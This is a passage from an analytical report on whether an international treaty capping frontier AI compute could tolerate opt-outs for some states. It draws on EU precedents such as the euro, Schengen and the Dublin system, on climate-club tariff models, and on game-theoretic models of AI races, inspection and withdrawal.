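Kölliker tested the theory on four policies. He judged that monetary union, the Schengen free-travel area and the Dublin Convention on asylum had succeeded, and that all three were strongly excludable network goods. The fourth, tax harmonisation, concerned a common-pool resource and had proved extraordinarily difficult.

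Members of a monetary union save the cost of changing money and avoid exchange-rate risk, and they save more as more of their trading partners join. Countries that stay out usually miss these benefits, but there are exceptions. Montenegro uses the euro without having joined, though it has no vote on interest rates.

The five founders of Schengen agreed to remove checks at their shared borders. According to Thomas Gehring, as summarised by Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, other countries followed because they had to choose between accepting rules the five had already written and giving up passport-free travel. Stricter checks at the area's outer border, in his account, increased the disadvantages of staying out.

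Schengen was less attractive to states that already had part of what it offered. *Costs and Benefits of Differentiated Integration* (Gaisbauer, 2010) points out that Britain and Ireland had already lifted checks at their land border and Denmark had long had a passport union with its Nordic neighbours. Denmark eventually joined Schengen with those neighbours, but Britain and Ireland kept their checks on travellers from the Schengen area.

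The Dublin Convention of 1990 set rules for which country must handle an asylum application. A country can use these rules to send an applicant to another country only if both take part, so a country that stays out gets nothing from them. Denmark later had an opt-out from EU asylum law, but it joined the Dublin system in 2006 through a separate agreement.

Tax harmonisation worked the other way. Luxembourg gained from Germany's tax on interest only because it did not have one itself. When Germany began to withhold 10% of interest income in January 1989, savers moved so much money to Luxembourg that the German government abolished the tax within six months.

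According to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig, Kölliker's 2006 book extended the analysis to 15 cases from the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s and found support for a second prediction, that the willing states are themselves less likely to go ahead when they cannot exclude the others from the benefits. For an AI treaty, this would mean that the final stage might never start without the reluctant state, even if the treaty let the others proceed.

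### Why Britain and Denmark still refused the euro

Britain and Denmark never adopted the euro, although Kölliker's theory implies that monetary union should have exerted the strongest pull on outsiders. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute this to referendums that governments lost or expected to lose. Danish voters rejected the euro in 2000, by 53% to 47%. Kölliker conceded that his theory leaves out ideology and domestic constraints, so it predicts the pull on a country but not whether the country will join. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting what a particular government will do.

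The record of other opt-outs also gives the theory only limited support. Von Ondarza found that, by 2013, social policy was the only field in which some members had gone ahead and all the others had later joined them. Britain accepted the common rules on employment after Labour won the 1997 election, and Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute this to the government's change of ideology rather than to any disadvantage of staying out.

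Kölliker may also have misjudged what kind of good the euro is. Anghel and Jones (2025) argue in *From Club to Commons* that the EU, including the single currency, may have started as a club but has come to resemble a common-pool resource. During the euro crisis, for instance, heavy borrowing by some members threatened the currency they all shared. An outsider could reasonably have seen that as a reason to stay out.

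### The AI final stage, part by part

A binding limit on frontier development would produce some benefits directly, and its members could attach others to it:

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | Public good |
| Customers, investment and power that restrained states give up | No, staying out is how a state gets them | Common-pool resource |
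| Advanced chips | Yes, if members control the supply | Private good |
| Cloud services | Yes, if members control the providers | Private good |
| Access to members' markets | Yes | Excludable network good |
| Shared safety research | Yes, until someone publishes or leaks it | Club good |

If a compute cap prevented a dangerous model from escaping human control, people in the exempt state would be safer too, and neither inspections nor customs controls could withhold that benefit from them. The exempt state would also gain more from its capability lead as more of its competitors accepted the cap, just as Luxembourg would have gained more if France had also begun to withhold tax on interest.

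In the formula, lower risk adds nothing to w, and the capability lead adds to d. Suppose k is again 6 and the exempt state gains 2 from each member's restraint. Five members would have to withhold benefits worth more than 16 to bring the exempt state in, and eight would have to withhold more than 22. Each extra member therefore makes the exempt state more likely to join only if that member can withhold something worth more than 2.

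The comparison with taxes assumes that the exempt state wants a lead. But it might train large models mainly because it fears that a rival will do so first, in which case the rival's restraint would reduce its need to continue. *International Unions* (2022) distinguishes public goods, where a country does less when others do more, from much of European integration, where each country wants to do more when others do. AI restraint could fit either pattern, depending on why governments are racing. Either motive could explain the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, but a government that was only afraid would probably show more interest in a mutual limit than either of them has.

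The benefits that members can withhold also have drawbacks as penalties, most clearly in the case of safety research. If the exempt state were training the world's most capable models, refusing to share the research would endanger everyone, because that state's companies might not know how to control the models. Members would be better off sharing most of the research and withholding only work that could also make models more capable.

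Whether members can exclude outsiders is partly a matter of choice. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) argues that new technology or policy can create ways to exclude people from a good that used to be open to all. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner renews a licence, which would let members withhold computing power even after the chips are sold. Companies can also make exclusion impossible by publishing a model for anyone to download. The European Policy Centre's *The end of European public goods* argues that Europe has done best when it turned public goods into club goods, as with the single market.

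No chip design could stop a state that stays out from benefiting from a lower risk of catastrophe. The members would have to attach a separate penalty to staying out, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with non-parties.

### How a tariff changes who joins

In *Overcoming Crisis in the European Union*, Schimmelfennig gives climate policy as an example of a good that invites free riding, and writes that costs falling on outsiders encourage them to join. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled an agreement that would impose such costs. Members would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content.

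The model divides the world into 15 regions, each of which maximises its own income after the costs of climate damage, emission cuts and tariffs. A region acting alone counts only the damage it suffers itself. In a simplified version of the model with equal emission intensities, the average carbon price without cooperation would therefore be about 12% of the efficient level.

Nordhaus then looked for stable coalitions, in which no region or group of regions could do better by joining or leaving. He started with a set of members, picked regions at random and switched them in or out. If those regions gained from the change, he kept it and tried again. He did this for all 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates from 0% to 10%.

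Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. A simulated coalition that began with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol also collapsed. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, tariffs of 3% or more achieved all the potential gains from cooperation, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

His example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 4% and a club that all the other high-income countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices:

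| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would be $8.2 billion better off staying out if there were no tariffs, but with them it gains $44.1 billion by joining. Most of that gain comes from charging tariffs on the remaining outsiders, which improves its terms of trade. The threat is more believable than most sanctions because the countries that impose the penalty profit from it. But this source of gain disappears if everyone else has already joined. If the United States were the only country outside, a 2% tariff would cost it about $10 billion a year.

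A higher carbon price makes membership much more expensive but does not increase the harm a tariff does to outsiders. At moderate tariffs, so many regions left that the average carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. A very strict compute cap could likewise attract so few states that it restrained less development than a looser one.

A tariff that works for carbon may also be far too small for AI. The $15.6 billion penalty would be about $31 billion if it had grown in line with the American economy since 2011. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together made capital investments of more than $350 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres and equipment for AI. That spending does not measure the national benefit of AI, but it suggests that a government would accept a fairly large tariff to protect that benefit.

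Nordhaus assumes that outsiders won't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to prohibit retaliation. He also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, beyond which damage would be unlimited, and says that they would raise different problems. Many people want an AI treaty because they fear such a threshold, so his figures are a better guide to how penalties work than to how large they should be.

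Iverson (2024) adds a second tier to the club. Countries in it must charge a fixed fraction of the first tier's average carbon price or face tariffs. First-tier members then have a reason to raise their own carbon prices, because the second tier has to match part of any increase. In his model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the EU. This arrangement achieves about a third of the efficient reduction in emissions, four and a half times as much as countries would achieve without coordination.

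An AI treaty could copy this by tying the exempt state's looser limit to the members' compute cap, so that the limit fell whenever the members tightened the cap. But Iverson's first tier contains two of the world's largest markets. A first tier without the United States or China would have much less to threaten outsiders with.

### Who could withhold what in 2026

If the United States opted out, the full members could not credibly threaten its supply of chips, as explained earlier. They could still put tariffs on its exports or keep its AI services out of their markets. But exports are only about 11% of American output, and recent disputes suggest that the United States would retaliate. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A month later, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports and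 held back the countermeasures it had prepared. Governments that gave way in those disputes would probably not start a tariff war over a compute cap.

If China opted out and the United States was a full member, the members would control much more of what the exempt state needed. But they already withhold a lot of it. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Netherlands does not let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines there. Members cannot threaten to cut off sales they already restrict, but they could offer to allow them if China accepted the cap. Inspectors would then have to check that China did not use the new chips to break it.

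China might not trust such an offer. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received 25% of the revenue. By November 2026 his administration was tightening the restrictions again. China has also discouraged its companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States allowed, which suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than the extra computing power.

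China could also retaliate. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and some chip-making equipment. When it restricted exports of several of them in 2025, carmakers in other countries had to stop some production, and the United States soon agreed to a truce that eased restrictions on both sides.

Pressure would work better on a chip importer such as the United Arab Emirates, which is planning very large data centres that depend on American chips. If the United States made further deliveries conditional on accepting the cap, the Emirates would probably accept it quickly. American companies also provide well over half of the world's cloud computing, so the United States could impose the same condition on countries that rent their computing power.

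Chinese open-weight models weaken this pressure. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of strong models, so anyone with enough chips can run them. The best of these models are somewhat behind the leading American ones but good enough for many purposes. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. A country that lost access to American AI services could run a Chinese model instead, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

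If China had an opt-out and its companies kept publishing their best models, companies in the full member states could use models that the cap forbade them to train, so China would have less of an advantage over them. But publication would also spread any dangerous capabilities to everyone, which the final stage is partly meant to prevent.

### What would bring an opted-out party in

Full members have a realistic chance of bringing in an opted-out party if it depends on them for chips or sales, cannot easily retaliate, and would lose more from losing access to their chips and markets than it would gain from their restraint. Many middle-sized countries would meet these conditions if the United States were a full member. China might meet them if the members could credibly offer it chips and it did not expect to overtake them by staying out. The United States does not meet these conditions in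 2026.

A chip embargo is better than a tariff for this purpose because it withholds something valuable from the exempt state and also limits how large a lead that state can build while the others hold back. A tariff makes the lead more expensive but doesn't stop it from growing.

The attractive parts of the final stage would also have to be available only to parties that accept the cap. When the EU took over Schengen's rules in the late 1990s, outsiders could choose which parts to join. Gaisbauer found that they tended to want shared databases and similar network goods and to refuse the rest. Britain later connected to Schengen's police database while keeping its border checks. An opted-out party that could buy chips from full members under a side deal would have little reason to accept a limit on how it used them.

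A government that these pressures cannot sway might still join if it came to see joining as less of a burden. If American officials came to see the cap as protection against their own companies' models, k in the formula would fall and might become negative. Britain accepted the employment rules in 1997 because of this kind of change at home.

The full members could unintentionally make such late entry harder. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig describe a model by Jensen and Slapin in which the remaining members choose deeper integration once the reluctant ones have lost their vote, so the policy moves further from what the outsiders would accept. If the members of an AI treaty lowered their cap from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations after the United States opted out, a later American government willing to accept the original cap might refuse the new one. The treaty could let the United States enter at the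 original cap and give it a few years to reach the lower one.

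## Whether a state that opts out can overtake those that restrain themselves

If an exempt state never accepts the final stage, the full members must consider what it can build while they hold back. A country years behind them would need a long time to reach their cap. One that is a few months behind could pass them before they had agreed on a response, and one that already leads would pull further ahead. Some of the disagreement about opt-outs probably arises because people have different countries in mind.

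Several recent papers model this kind of competition, but none includes an opt-out, so applying their results to one takes some inference. Their answers also often depend on numbers nobody has measured.

### How far behind China is

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Other estimates compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models were four months behind on average from January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) puts the gap on December 3 at 93 days for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. In October, Kimi scored above all but one American model on a widely used index (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

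China looks further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in October at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

These estimates cover only released models, and companies on both sides also have unreleased ones. They also describe the gap while the leader is still advancing. A reasonable range for the gap is three to seven months, which makes China a close follower for any treaty whose parties meet once a year.

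### Whether an exempt state would use its freedom

A government that feared losing control of its own models might obtain an exemption and never use it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled the choice for two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each either races towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost all economically relevant work, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Their decisions depend on four variables:

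- The capability gap, Δ, combines computing power, research progress and economic size. A larger gap gives the frontrunner a better chance of winning.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where a state loses nothing by coming second, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, falls on both states. The value of winning safely is 1, so if C is 3, losing control is three times as bad as winning safely is good.
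- Uncertainty, σ, is about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take to build. When σ is high, a lead counts for less.

A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A state prefers to pause against a rival that is pausing if

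C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e⁻ᴮ) × q − 1

and against a rival that is racing if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (eᴮ − 1) × q − 1

These conditions fit an opt-out quite well. A full member has promised to pause, so the first condition shows whether the exempt state would do the same without a promise. The second shows whether the full member would still want to pause if the exempt state raced. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are:

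| | Exempt state pauses voluntarily if C is at least | Full member keeps pausing against a racing exempt state if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full member well ahead (88% chance of winning) | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| The two level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Exempt state well ahead (88% chance of winning) | Any value | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible outcomes into four "worlds". In "safe harmony" both states pause, so an exemption would do no harm because its holder would not use it. In "preemption" both states race, and a full member would want to break the cap or withdraw. The final stage would then probably collapse.

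An opt-out could do the most damage in the "trust" world, where both states would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to. Two evenly matched rivals are in this position when C is between 1.6 and 8.9. A mutual promise might reassure them, but an opt-out removes one state's half of it. Inspections could partly replace the missing promise, because the full member would see that the exempt state was not using its chips for very large training runs.

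In the "subversion" world, the frontrunner pauses out of fear and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. This happens when the full member is well ahead and C is between 1.4 and 3.6. The opt-out does not weaken compliance here, since the full member wants to pause anyway, but the laggard's racing is still dangerous. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. If it wins, the risk of catastrophe is 15%, so the overall risk is about 6%.

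The last row of the table suggests that a state with a comfortable lead would willingly pause if its rivals did. The American government has not behaved that way, perhaps because it puts a much lower value on C or does not regard its lead as comfortable. A government that asks for an exemption usually has a use for it in mind, so full members should not count on safe harmony.

Some of these thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds for level rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, a level exempt state pauses voluntarily only when C is at least 2.9. The 15% is a fairly rough figure, which Roussel and colleagues based on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

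The model also allows a state to pause and still win. A full member under a compute cap would give up more than a pausing state does in the model, so the model probably understates how much a state would lose by restraining itself. The two states choose only once, whereas a real government could keep to the cap for a year, see its lead shrink and then change its mind.

### When a leader gains by waiting

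In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can adjust their speed at any time. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but applying them to an opted-out state is a further inference.

Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only when the more capable firm exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

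Two strategies are central to the analysis. Under racing, both firms go at full speed for ever. Under pacing, two level firms advance together at the speed of safety knowledge. Which of them can last depends on the "effective hazard", the constant risk of disaster that would make racing worth as much as it is under the model's actual, changing risk:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
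- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what the firms expect of each other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and g is ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They differ because a firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows too. It still gives up some growth in profit, but it avoids the harm that the rival's progress would have done. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 at g = 0.9, so a much smaller risk is enough to make pacing possible.

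Under pacing, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader lets it catch up in return for a safer future. A leader at the edge of what is safe slows to the rate at which safety knowledge grows, and one slightly past that edge may stop until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. Once level, the two firms pace together. The leader will not give up its lead if safety knowledge is too far behind, because waiting would then cost too much profit and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime.

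The leader's willingness to slow down also depends on the follower stopping when it draws level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, in the middle range, and the follower never stops racing. For each unit of its initial profit, the leader gets 0.3396 if it slows until the follower catches up and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore races from the start, although doing so gains it only about 1.5%.

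An exemption that let a follower catch up with the full members and then required it to stop would look like pacing. This is close to the duty, discussed earlier, not to exceed a stated capability, with the ceiling set at the members' level. An unlimited exemption looks more like a follower that never stops. Even when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh show only that a leader facing such a rival gains by pacing briefly before it races again.

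Governments might be more patient than these firms, which care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms considered the harm to everyone else.

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Neither of these models runs on a calendar. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models the competition in months. A follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it. If the follower's own research moves at speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower catches up after

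T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The 12 months is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the share of diffusion is calculated from it. The formula is still useful for other gaps. If about 80% of the follower's progress comes from diffusion, it needs roughly twice the length of the gap to catch up, or about six months for a three-month gap and 14 months for a seven-month gap. With no diffusion and a constant research speed, it would need three months and seven months.

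Gan's scenario begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. If both states race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and works on safety while a follower six months behind races, the chance is 29%, close to the 27% when both pause for 12 months. In this model, then, the follower's opt-out does very little harm for the first year. It does more harm after that, because a leader pausing alone has to restart at month 12 or let the follower pass. If both states are pausing, they can continue, and the risk falls to 7% after 24 months.

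These figures assume that the first state to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, for example by stopping it. Without that assumption, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%, and even a 24-month mutual pause leaves it at 79%. An opt-out for a follower therefore looks acceptable only if the leader could eventually make the follower's programme safe or stop it.

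An opt-out for the leader is much worse. In Gan's scenario, the leader causes a catastrophe 75% of the time when it races with no rival. If the follower accepted the final stage and stopped at the outset, the total risk would fall only from 80% to 75%. Full members that trail the exempt state would sacrifice a lot for a small improvement in safety.

Being overtaken might also matter less than it seems. Gan assumes that the follower's own research, at the same level of capability, runs at only 13% of the leader's pace, so the follower slows down once it has nobody to learn from. Even if the leader waits 36 months and falls behind, it finishes first after restarting, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is dangerous only if the follower can use it quickly, perhaps for a cyberattack or to gain a military advantage.

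A leader can also slow down without stopping. To stay ahead in the main example, it has to use about 0.85% of its computing power to make models more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. Under a compute cap that allowed slow progress, a leader could in principle stay ahead of a weak follower for years. But with that minimum effort and ordinary spending on safety, the chance of a catastrophe is 72% even though the leader stays ahead, and most of that risk comes from the follower's models.

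Full members could gain some time by slowing the follower down. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while slowing its own research by 25%, which chip restrictions might achieve, adds 1.5 months. If most of an exempt state's progress comes from diffusion, members would need to be careful about which test methods and results they share with it in stage one.

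### What inspectors would have to notice

The exempt state may start racing later, or secretly exceed a ceiling it has promised to respect. In both cases, the full members' warning time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if nobody trains a larger model, because the stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. On that assumption, a follower that starts racing on the first day of a pause needs 12 months to catch up, one that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. Annual inspections that were frequent enough at first would soon be too infrequent.

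Gan uses a simple game to work out how long a mutual pause can last under these conditions. Each state gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch a violation in time with probability p, the violator can expect 1 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p), so violating is no better than complying when p is at least 32%. As the time for a response shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to reach 32%, and their costs rise. Neither state will pay more for inspection than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating rather than racing.

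In the main example, inspection becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. The date depends on several things:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never worth starting |
| A state needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Both states commit to the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
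| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never worth starting |

Gan warns that these are illustrations, not estimates of how long a treaty would last, because there is no evidence for how much states value survival and control. With the much higher risks of the main scenario in place of the game's mild ones, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The 32% standard makes cheating unattractive on average, but a state that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of getting away with it.

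The game describes two states that have both promised to stop, so it applies most directly to full members watching each other. It also applies to an exempt state with a ceiling, but not to one without a ceiling, because that state would have nothing to hide.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. If each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay of L, a firm that starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before anyone notices. Pacing fails however short the delay when the hazard is low, and works at any delay when the hazard is high. In between, it generally survives only if the delay is below a limit. With α, β and g as before, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples that limit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.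 An inspector who only counts chips would not shorten it, so the illustrative treaty's second stage would need access to internal models as well as data centres.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a study of hardware-enabled guarantees, consider a technical way to speed up detection. AI chips would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been doing or block forbidden uses. An appendix tests whether two powers would keep to an agreement built on such chips. Cooperating is worth 1 to each of them, winning a race is worth v, and losing is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first state to defect wins with probability p, defection does not pay as long as

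v × (1 − d) × p < 1

If the value of winning (v) is 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe (d) is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. Aarne and Petrie think that quick detection would keep the chance well below that, because the other state could respond before the defector gained much of a lead. But if the value of winning is 2, the limit falls to 56%, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about a third to raise it to 75%.

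If the treaty still holds full members to the cap while an opted-out party races, that party's chance of winning keeps rising, even if its racing is detected quickly.

The same inequality helps explain why a leader might ask for an exemption. Assuming again that v is 1.5, a state with an 80% chance of winning would accept full membership only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Aarne and Petrie point out that a laggard could offer concessions to make cooperation worth more to the leader. Full members could try this before agreeing to an opt-out.

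### How quickly members could get out

Members that can leave the final stage quickly have less to fear from an exempt rival. Finke considers a case in which China and the members of NATO have accepted a compute cap, and a much weaker state outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. That state would still have to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site would take 12. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could resume training by the time the new site opened. That is fairly short for a treaty. Of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites, about 28% had notice periods of four months or less.

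An exempt AI power would already have its data centres, so construction would not delay it, and the time members had to respond would depend on how far behind it was. Four months' notice of withdrawal leaves some room if the exempt state needs 14 months to catch up, as in the calculation for a seven-month gap. If it needs six months, members would have to give notice within two months of seeing it start. If it is three months behind and barely depends on diffusion, it would pass them before the notice period ended. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which has no opt-outs, requires 12 months' notice, which could leave a member bound for half a year or more after a close rival had overtaken it.

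Finke assumes that the members cannot reliably predict when the other state will expand its computing power. They could predict this for a party that had opted out, because inspectors would see new sites under construction. Such predictions would matter most for a country that still had to build its capacity.

Finke would include a right of withdrawal only because a state outside the limit might be able to develop frontier AI. Otherwise Finke would leave it out, partly because governments have used it controversially in other treaties. An opt-out for a capable state therefore gives every full member a good reason to demand a right of withdrawal, just as a powerful state outside the treaty would.

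### Distant followers, close rivals and leaders

Full members could probably tolerate an opt-out for a distant follower, at least for a year or two. Gan's example gives a rough idea of how distant. For the leader to have enough warning on the first day of a pause, the follower must need at least 6.9 months to catch up. Leaving diffusion aside, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would have to be at least 11.6 months behind, one with half as much 7.3 months, and one with a quarter as much 4.9 months. Most countries that import their AI chips would be much further behind than that.

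China, at three to seven months behind, is much closer to being able to overtake. If it had a quarter of America's computing power and a seven-month lag, the American government could restrain its companies for a while without being overtaken. It could not do so for long if China were only three months behind or had similar computing power. An opt-out for China would then be tolerable only with a ceiling close to the full members' level, inspectors who could see internal models, and a quick way out for the members.

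If the United States opted out, it would not overtake the other states, because it is already ahead. But under these models, the other states would have little reason to accept the final stage without the United States.

The judgment on close rivals is the least certain, because it depends on how much a short lead is worth. If winning brings lasting dominance, an equal rival with an exemption is very hard to tolerate. The case for restraint is stronger if the loser can catch up later and share most of the benefits. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which a full member keeps pausing against an equal rival that is racing from 8.9 to 5.9.

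The risk of catastrophe is just as uncertain. Aarne and Petrie use 10% for an uncontrolled race, Roussel and colleagues 15% for a winner that has raced, and Gan 75% for a leader racing alone. These figures measure slightly different things, but they vary far too much for a single model to establish a safe length of exemption. The measured gap between the leading states could be more useful to negotiators, since they can update it every few months and shorten the exemption if the gap closes.

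## What the euro's record shows about opt-outs and compliance

The euro's record can be compared with the models of AI competition, because Britain and Denmark stayed out of the final stage while other EU states took part and promised to control their budgets. Supporters of opt-outs can look for signs that exempt states eventually join, and critics for signs that full members took their own promises less seriously. The evidence on later entry is much clearer than the evidence on compliance.

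### Whether the exempt states joined later

Denmark came closest to giving up its opt-out from the euro. Its government held a referendum on joining in September 2000 and lost, despite the backing of most of the large parties. No Danish government has tried again.

Denmark nevertheless follows the European Central Bank (ECB) more closely than its legal position requires. Since 1999 its central bank has kept the krone within 2.25% of a fixed rate of about 7.46 to the euro, usually by changing interest rates when the ECB does, although Denmark has no vote on the ECB's decisions. In October 2008 the Danish central bank had to raise its rate to defend the krone while the ECB was cutting. In early 2015 it cut its rate to −0.75% to stop the krone from rising. The European Commission's *Convergence Report 2026* (2026) uses Denmark as one of the three countries whose low inflation sets the standard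 for joining the euro.

The AI equivalent would be a state that refused a compute cap but trained no model above it. The full members would benefit a lot from this restraint, although they could not rely on it lasting.

Danish voters gave up a different opt-out in June 2022, when they voted to join the EU's common defence policy a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to Schimmelfennig and Tekin, in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union*, this was the first time a referendum had ended a Danish opt-out. A 2015 vote on the justice and home affairs opt-out had failed. The defence opt-out had lasted almost 30 years, and the war probably did more to end it than the experience of membership.

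The British government elected in 1997 said it favoured the euro in principle, but Gordon Brown, the chancellor, made entry depend on five economic tests. The British economy had to have converged with the euro area and be flexible enough to cope with problems, and joining had to be good for investment, for financial services, and for growth and jobs. The tests had no numerical thresholds, and the Treasury itself judged whether they had been met. In June 2003 it concluded that Britain clearly passed only the test on financial services, and it never carried out another full assessment. A state that had opted out of a compute cap could use similar tests to stay out indefinitely while sounding willing to join.

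Brown made the Bank of England independent in 1997, a step the treaty required of full members and Denmark but not of Britain. He wanted to make the government's promises on inflation more credible, so Britain adopted part of the final stage for its own reasons despite being exempt.

It is hard to say whether the opt-out contributed to Britain's departure from the EU. During the euro crisis, euro members needed closer integration. In December 2011 David Cameron, the prime minister, blocked a treaty change they wanted, so they made a separate treaty. Before the 2016 referendum, Cameron negotiated protections for states outside the euro, which lapsed when voters chose to leave. The euro may have made Britain more marginal in the EU, but immigration and sovereignty played a larger part in the campaign, and Denmark stayed in the EU with several opt-outs of its own.

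Sweden has stayed out of the euro without an opt-out. It joined the EU in 1995 and has a legal duty to adopt the currency once it passes the entry tests. Voters rejected the euro in 2003 by 55.9% to 42.0%, and governments since have kept the krona out of the exchange-rate mechanism, so Sweden always fails the exchange-rate test. In 2026 it passed the tests on prices, public finances and interest rates, according to CDE Almería's *El informe de convergencia examina los avances de los Estados miembros*.

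Swedish governments maintain that joining the mechanism is voluntary. EU institutions disagree, but the Commission has never taken Sweden to court, probably because forcing a currency on voters who had rejected it would cause far more trouble than letting Sweden stay out. Interviews with officials and other experts suggest that the Commission informally accepted this before Swedes voted on EU membership in 1994, but refused to put another opt-out in writing. The informal arrangement still set a precedent, since Czechia, Hungary and Poland have stayed out in much the same way.

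Sweden may still decide to adopt the euro. On December 4, 2026, its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, announced that a commission would study the pros and cons of the euro, according to Xinhua's *Sweden to study whether to adopt euro* (2026). But in a survey in May, 52.1% of voters said they would vote against the euro and only 28.7% for it. *Will Sweden join the euro?* (Pedersen, 2026) points out that the four governing parties have agreed only on an inquiry. One of them, the Liberals, wants a referendum in 2030.

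The 13 states that have joined the EU since 2004 got no opt-out from the euro either. Winzen and Schimmelfennig explain that candidates have little bargaining power because they need the EU's market much more than the EU needs theirs. Seven of the 13 had adopted the euro by 2015. Croatia followed in 2023, and Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area in January 2026, according to the ECB's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* (2026).

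| | Legal position | Situation in December 2026 |
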